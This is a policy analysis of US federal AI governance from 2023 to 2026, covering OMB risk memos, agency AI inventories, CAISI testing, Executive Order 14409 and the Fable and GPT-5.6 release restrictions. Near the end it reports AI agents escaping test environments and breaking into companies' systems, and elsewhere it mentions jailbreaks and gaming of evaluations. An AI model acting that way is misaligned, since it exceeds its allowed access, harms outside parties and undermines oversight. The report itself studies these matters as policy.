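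Existing law partly explains why these safeguards stayed. Two statutes require OMB to issue guidance on government AI that takes civil rights into account, and one of them requires the inventories. Trump's 2020 order told agencies to fix or retire AI that did not meet its principles, so the rule that agencies must comply or stop using a system had a Republican precedent. These earlier requirements account well for the framework of M-25-21, but less well for details such as the independent reviewer and the appeal, which the statutes do not spell out.

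The law also doesn't explain one of the cuts. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to identify best practices for finding and reducing "discriminatory impact or bias" against protected groups. A memo that doesn't mention bias or discriminatory effects probably doesn't fully meet this requirement. OMB's next biennial update under the act is due by about April 2027.

Friedler and Selbst mention staff only in a footnote. Lynne Parker worked on AI policy at OSTP in the first Trump administration, stayed for a time under Biden, and returned as OSTP's principal deputy director in 2025. Michael Kratsios, who now runs OSTP, was the first Trump administration's chief technology officer. Both would have known the 2020 order well, but OMB wrote the memo, so their jobs at OSTP are weak evidence that either shaped its wording.

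A better explanation, found in the same footnote, is that editing the existing memo was the quickest way to produce a new one. Trump had given OMB only 60 days, and the AI in Government Act requires public consultation. The officials who had drafted the first memo and worked through more than 200 comments would not have wanted to start again. This explanation probably deserves more weight than Friedler and Selbst give it.

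The main explanation for why the safeguards stayed is that agencies need instructions. An official who reads in an executive order that AI should be "accountable" still has to know what to test, who signs and what to report. Any administration that wants agencies to use AI has to answer those questions. This explains why OMB replaced the memo instead of just cancelling it, but not why the answers stayed so similar.

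Friedler and Selbst's example from Canada shows that the safeguards could have been different. Canadian officials fill in a questionnaire about a system's purpose, setting and risks. Their answers produce a score that places the system in a tier, which determines the level of review and who must approve it. Steps to reduce risk lower the score, so a department can substitute one safeguard for another. Vought could have ordered something similar, but he kept Biden's fixed list of practices, most likely because it already existed, agencies had begun to follow it, and the parts he disliked were easy to delete.

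### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had a year to implement the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave one of the fullest public answers. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or returned them to development, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. Its updated inventory lists only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

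Some agencies' statements did not match their own inventories. A NASA spokesperson said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but according to the inventory, NASA was still developing the monitoring and had not completed the independent review. The State Department had met some of the requirements for its two remaining high-impact uses but listed no appeal process for either. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to stop any uses, but its inventory did not sort them by risk, so outsiders could not check this claim.

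Around the deadline, two agencies stopped classifying some of their systems as high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency relabeled a records management system, and the Energy Department relabeled two Microsoft Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes are easy to defend, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety. The timing is more awkward, because relabeling a system exempted it from the remaining safeguards just as they became compulsory.

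Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it did not need a waiver.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. This does not prove that they broke the rules, and Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But Justice and Homeland Security use AI in policing and immigration, where a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom. One of Homeland Security's high-impact tools is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person's face and check it against a database. In December 2024,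 Homeland Security had published a detailed account of which systems complied, which needed more time, and why.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024 and that it was "pretty concerning" if some were still struggling to report progress. Anex-Ries also saw the memos' similarity as a sign of broad support for safeguards. The text of the memos makes that view plausible, but it is harder to reconcile with five large departments having nothing to show on the day.

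Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. It counted an entry as incomplete if an agency had marked a safeguard as "in process" for a system it was already using. A blank field may mean that the agency did the work but didn't report it, and some agencies updated their entries around the deadline. The figure is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of missing safeguards, though someone checking whether a particular system is safe cannot tell the two apart.

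A shortage of specialists may be part of the problem. Brookings counted 318 federal job postings in 2024 that mentioned AI skills. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, it counted only 160 postings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the experts hired under Biden were still on probation when the Trump administration was cutting staff in early 2025, so they were among the easiest to dismiss. Nobody has published how many left.

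### What the 2025 inventory counted

OMB's 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses of AI, but news reports disagreed on how fast the total had grown. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put the increase at 105 percent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70 percent. Both did the arithmetic correctly but started from different totals for 2024:

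- The first release, in December 2024, had 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, and 3,611 is 105.5 percent more.
- The fuller release of January 2025 had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, and 3,611 is 69.3 percent more.

The lower figure is better because it compares two full years of reporting. The higher one counts agencies that reported late in 2024 as if they had started using AI in 2025.

Even 69 percent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 after it started to include research and development projects, and it told FedScoop that it had not greatly changed what it was doing. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51 percent, and some of that increase may also come from better reporting.

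The inventory has exemptions for defense and intelligence, and Brookings notes that it also does not account for AI introduced through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project the administration launched in early 2025.

Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact, up from 351 under Biden's two categories. VA had 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 48 percent. Because the total number of uses grew faster, the share that had to meet the minimum practices fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. NASA's research projects are part of the reason, since only one of NASA's uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14 percent.

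A comparison of individual systems is more informative than the totals. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 received the equivalent label, "high-impact", in the later inventory and 32 did not. Eight other uses became high-impact for the first time. These results support Friedler and Selbst's view that the two memos cover largely the same systems. But the comparison covers only 207 of the 351 uses classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, because many agencies renamed uses or left out identification numbers.

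The 32 downgraded uses include nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement. One downgraded tool helps FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not a principal basis for a decision.

Agencies used the same reason for many of the 110 uses in a new class, "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". They put about one use in this class, and so outside the rules, for every four they accepted as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test was "extremely narrow". Friedler said the test made little technical sense, because AI usually informs a person who then decides, and suggested asking only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

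Friedler's suggestion would be easier to apply, but the phrase was already in the definitions of the 2024 memo, to which Friedler contributed. Vought extended it to the list of presumed uses. A test that covered any tool with a part in a decision would also include many trivial ones, such as a program that sorts applications by date, unless OMB kept the requirement of a significant effect on someone.

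Offices also apply the test differently. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement took uses out of the high-impact category when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on its uses while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. The other office's classification seems wrong, because PATTERN has helped determine who is eligible for early release.

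The public also has less information than it did. Friedler told FedScoop that some agencies had removed details from their 2024 entries, including VA's descriptions of how it managed the risks of particular tools. VA may still be managing those risks with the same care, but outsiders can no longer tell from the inventory. The government's AI.gov website used to collect agencies' inventories and compliance plans. According to Brookings, it now carries speeches, fact sheets and executive actions.

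### The "unbiased AI" rules

While OMB removed the word "bias" from its rules on risk, the White House gave the word another meaning in its rules on buying AI. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", Executive Order 14319, treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological bias, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes. The 2024 memo had required agencies to protect equity, but the new order expects their suppliers to keep it out of the AI they sell to the government.

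OMB put the order into practice on December 11, 2025, with memo M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It sets two principles for language models:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
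- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be nonpartisan, and its developer should not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its answers. There is an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see.

Under the 2024 memo, agencies looked for bias by comparing results. If a fraud detector wrongly flagged Black applicants twice as often as white ones, that counted as bias even if nobody intended it. M-26-04's neutrality principle instead treats bias as a slant that a developer puts into a model on purpose. A chatbot deliberately trained to favor one party's tax plan would violate the principle. The fraud detector would not, because nobody designed the disparity and the tool is probably not a language model. The administration's wider policy on discrimination also shifted from unequal effects toward intent.

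The new rules apply to chatbots, which are now common in government. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A civil servant who asks a chatbot about a disputed historical event should get an accurate answer, and few people would object to that.

Agencies enforce the guidance against "woke" AI through contracts. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), an agency must get enough information from the seller to judge whether a model complies. A company close to the model's developer should be able to provide more than a distant reseller. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. OMB also wants agencies to apply the guidance to image and voice tools.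 Trump's order allows exceptions for national security systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and Government Executive (2025) reported that OMB also told them to review existing contracts. In a May letter on applying the principles, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that agencies must enforce them when buying language models. It also identified M-25-21 as the memo that had replaced Biden's rules, so an agency that buys a language model for high-impact work has to follow both the principles and that memo.

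Brookings accepts that language models can have political leanings and that neutrality is a reasonable goal, but thinks a truly neutral system is difficult or impossible to build. Its larger concern is uneven enforcement. The Pentagon has worked with Elon Musk's xAI, although Brookings says the company has repeatedly updated its models to match Musk's political preferences. Meanwhile, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over "woke AI", surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, whether or not their uses met the minimum practices. The software appears 25 times in the inventory, according to Government Executive.

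The two memos could place conflicting demands on a supplier. Suppose an agency uses a language model to rank applicants for federal jobs and finds that it scores women lower than equally qualified men. M-25-21 requires the agency to deal with unlawful discrimination, so the agency might ask the developer to adjust the model. If the adjustment makes the ranking more accurate, it satisfies both memos. But if the developer can reduce the gap only by giving up a little accuracy, it might worry that a later reviewer would call the change an ideological judgment. The developer's safest course would then be to leave the model alone. M-25-21 also no longer clearly requires the agency to look for such a gap.

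## Government testing of frontier models from 2023 to 2026

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the effort to make AI developers report to the government, but the government continued to test their models under voluntary agreements between the companies and the Commerce Department. The new administration kept the office that ran the tests, renamed it and narrowed its work to national security. In June 2026 the administration went much further than Biden had, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models and getting OpenAI to restrict a third.

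### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST, which had written the AI Risk Management Framework. The institute had no regulatory powers. Its staff were to develop ways to measure dangerous abilities in advanced models, write testing guidance for developers, and run their own tests.

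The institute's own tests mattered because section 4.2 of Biden's order gave the government only the results of tests that companies had chosen to run. But the institute needed access to the models, which no law required companies to give it.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover other frontier developers.

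Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart still published some results from tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) on the Anthropic model, and they worked in most cases. Anthropic had already released the model when the report came out, and the institute could not have stopped the release.

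### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed on October 24, 2024, gave the institute a formal role. It became the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, and had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. Biden wanted to know whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
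- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously;
- automate the creation of other models with these abilities.

Other agencies received the classified work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, had to use its AI Security Center to develop rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities. The Energy Department had to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. The NSA's role in testing frontier models therefore began under Biden, although Trump later made it much more important.

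### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute was in a weak position when Trump took office because Congress had never established it by statute. Its first director left in February 2025. In March, Wired reported that a new agreement for the institute's outside research partners dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and made reducing ideological bias a priority.

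On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, but it would focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and covert influence, and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

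An office that works only on "demonstrable" risks will tend not to study whether a future model will evade the people in charge of it, because that is much harder to show in advance than a model's ability to find flaws in real software.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that AI agents built on the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The finding was useful to companies choosing a model, and it also suited an administration that wanted them to choose American ones.

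CAISI also expanded its testing of unreleased American models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). CAISI kept the voluntary access its predecessor had negotiated, extended it to more companies, and worked on several of the same dangers, so less changed than the new name suggests.

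### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, is mostly about building data centers, removing regulation and selling American AI abroad. It also contains a set of tasks on frontier risk, without deadlines:

- **Frontier models.** CAISI would lead evaluations of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks, together with developers and expert agencies.
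- **Biology.** Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers.
- **Cybersecurity.** The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center for sharing information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure.
- **Foreign models.** CAISI would look for backdoors and other security problems in systems from rival countries.
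- **Research.** The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead a program on how to understand AI systems, control them and make them more robust.

The biology task continued one from Executive Order 14110, but Trump's White House wanted enforcement rather than suppliers' own assurances. Developers had no new federal duties before June 2026, and the law firm Paul Weiss later described that period as "totally hands-off". The description is fair for regulation but leaves out the government's testing.

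### How Executive Order 14409 came about

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic gave early access only to a small group of critical infrastructure companies, which reportedly used the model to find thousands of flaws in widely used software, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The companies could then fix the flaws before attackers learned of them.

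In response, the White House drafted an order that would have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the administration pulled the draft on May 21, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies in competition with Chinese models. On June 2, Trump signed a version that shortened this period to 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine considers this the only substantive difference between the two versions.

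### The order step by step

Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains the full text. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process, in consultation with the White House and NIST:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at advanced cyber operations.
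2. They choose a threshold on it. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask during development whether its model will qualify.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

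The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, which can be well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to a group of banks on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1. The government's access could start on August 2, 60 days before the public release. The banks would then have a month to find and fix weaknesses in their software before criminals could use the model against them.

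Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He did not say what would happen if a model scored high enough on the benchmark to cause alarm. Arnold & Porter also noted that the order does not specify any consequences for declining to take part, and thought agencies might use that omission to create incentives.

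The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the evaluations, since they already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. It also calls on NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because no such criteria exist. Both proposals are sensible. The NSA has the expertise, but it also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so it has its own interest in what these models can find. Published criteria matter because trusted partners get the most advanced models before their competitors do.

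### Comparison with the 2023 reporting duty

| | Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned or actual training above a compute threshold | A score on the NSA's cyber benchmark |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Information on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
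| Compulsion | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Secrecy | Public thresholds, confidential answers | Classified benchmark and threshold |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The new trigger can catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, but it doesn't provide the early warning that Biden's order was meant to give.

In 2023, developers could estimate with simple multiplication whether a planned model would exceed the threshold. Now they have to ask the government, because the tests are classified. Tech Policy Press published a proposal to keep the tests classified but release a rough measure of compute or capability, so that companies would at least know whether to expect a review.

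Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the government's use of AI for national security. It directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to help companies protect data centers and advanced AI. The NSA now tests the strongest models and is also among the agencies due to use them.

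### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to the dates in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, on June 9 Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use with added safeguards against hacking. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

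Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that there was any emergency. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a method that broadly unlocked its hacking abilities.

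Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this account, but the government did not publish a competing one. The request Anthropic described is hard to classify, because both repairing software and breaking into it start with finding a flaw. Its comparison with GPT-5.5 is easier to check, since a tester could run both models on the same code. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute had found that jailbreaks usually worked on an Anthropic model, and nobody withdrew the model. Models were much more capable by 2026, so a successful jailbreak could do more damage, but the government never explained what level of damage it considered unacceptable.

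The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department used a power that lets it tell a single company, confidentially, that an export needs a license. The letter cited a regulation that covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied to nearly everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States.

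Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a German engineer on a work visa in Texas who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, while the model's weights and code stay on the company's servers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply would be that users could together ask Fable enough questions to train a copy from the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules do not treat sharing a finished program in this way as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The essay accepts that the rules probably do apply to employees who handle the weights directly.

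Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have created an export category for some model weights and could have given the department a clearer basis, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in 2025.

Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the department withdrew the controls a week later. Lutnick wrote in a letter reported by DW that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic restored access worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

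Anthropic's two most advanced products were unavailable for more than two weeks, and the company accepted reporting commitments to restore them. This happened under an administration that had attacked Biden's reporting requirement as a burden.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. The administration cleared a broad release by July 8.

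No known legal order forced OpenAI to do this, but it decided two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, which gave it good reason to treat a request as more than optional. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, 2026, a White House official told Reuters that the details of the voluntary tests were final. The tests measure hacking ability, but the official did not explain how the government would score models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House briefed companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the next day. Axios reported that it had no plans to publish the framework and would give details only to participating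 companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Most of what is publicly known comes from anonymous accounts of the briefings. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. Someone familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a frontier model. This is much looser than the precise classified threshold in Trump's order, though the NSA may have one that the briefings did not reveal.

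The administration also reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers would examine nearly the same product that customers would use, including its safeguards. But by then the developer would have little time to fix a serious problem and strong financial reasons to launch.

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework relies on cooperation, so it was never suited to the leading open models, which come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba. From a security standpoint, however, the exemption is backward, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours. Officials told companies that they were considering including open models, according to Mitchell's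 *SCOOP* (2026). Some smaller developers told Fortune they worried that the exemption might lead customers to prefer closed models, which would appear to have the government's approval.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it also asked which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. On October 30 the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws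 protect, and privileged internal discussion. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it withheld the records despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could train their models to do misleadingly well or badly on them, and the questions might show attackers which skills to look for. Those reasons do not apply to the government's legal authority or the rules for choosing partners.

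### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on both left and right say that the government has created a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It argues that the order, the action against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI together created this system, though no single step did. The center worries about favoritism, and imagines the government letting one party's national committee use a new model before an election while refusing the other party's.

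*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June. It called the program "de facto involuntary" and objected that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions unrelated to security.

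The administration says that the review is voluntary and that Trump expressly ruled out licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to advance innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. The action against Anthropic used export law, not the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited an official evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of technology reaching the wrong users.

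The order's disclaimer of a compulsory license is weaker evidence than it looks. As an article in Just Security points out, Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and the order relies on none. Export law gave the government another way to get a similar result.

The word "licensing" was literally correct for Anthropic in June, because the Commerce Department's letter required a license before any foreign national could use the models. It fits OpenAI less exactly, since the company agreed to a request, though probably under pressure. The evidence of licensing since August is weaker. A source told Axios that companies join to stay in the government's "good graces", which suggests pressure but does not show that officials have approved or blocked each release.

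The system also lacks the advantages of a real license, where an applicant can normally read the standard and appeal a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "the worst version" of licensing and suggests that the administration was mainly punishing Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on military use of its models. The timing makes that suspicion reasonable, but the government soon restricted GPT-5.6 as well, and it had no similar dispute with OpenAI.

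Some critics want the government to have more formal power. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order has the right structure but should have been mandatory. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Much of the dispute is therefore about who writes the rules and whether companies have access to them.

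### From safety to security

The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety (for example, aligning AI with human values) to AI security (for example, protecting AI from cyberattacks and other outside threats).

Plenty of evidence points to a shift. The administration removed "safety" from the institute's name, dropped fairness from the institute's agreement with its partners, and moved the most important decision from a civilian technical agency to the NSA. RUSI, a British defense think tank, similarly describes the events of June as the "securitisation" of frontier AI, in which officials quietly take over a question that had been a matter of open politics.

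But the contrast understates how much Biden's policy dealt with security. His order required companies to report how they protected their model weights, and two of its three examples of dangerous tasks were about weapons and cyberattacks. The definition of security also only partly fits Trump's order. The benchmark measures what a model could do to other people's computers, which Biden's officials would have called a safety problem as well. More accurately, the Trump administration kept the part of frontier-risk policy that concerns enemies and criminals, and gave much less attention to dangers that come from the model itself.

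### Loss of human control

The clearest example is the danger that a model might escape human control. It faded from the main documents over less than three years:

- **October 2023.** Executive Order 14110 names evasion of human control as one of three dangerous abilities, and developers have to report any tests for self-replication.
- **October 2024.** Biden's memorandum asks for tests of autonomous malicious behavior.
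- **June 2025.** Lutnick's examples of risks for CAISI are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- **July 2025.** The AI Action Plan treats control as a research topic, but does not include its loss among the risks that CAISI should evaluate.
- **June 2026.** Executive Order 14409 names only cyber capabilities. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable", but only those that national security agencies adopt.

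NSPM-11 shows that officials still care whether AI obeys its users. An army needs that from any weapon or planning tool. The requirement does not extend to a company's public models or to models it has not yet released.

That gap became more apparent in late July 2026, days before the White House finished its framework. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that some of its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

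A test of hacking ability is relevant to such cases, because an agent that cannot hack could not have broken into Hugging Face. But it measures only skill, so two models could get the same score even if one stays inside its test environment and the other leaves when it finds a way out. To tell them apart, testers would have to watch what each does when it can leave but has not been told to. The government may run such tests under CAISI's agreements, but Trump's order does not call for them. The framework also has no public standard for reporting incidents, according to Axios, whereas the European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.
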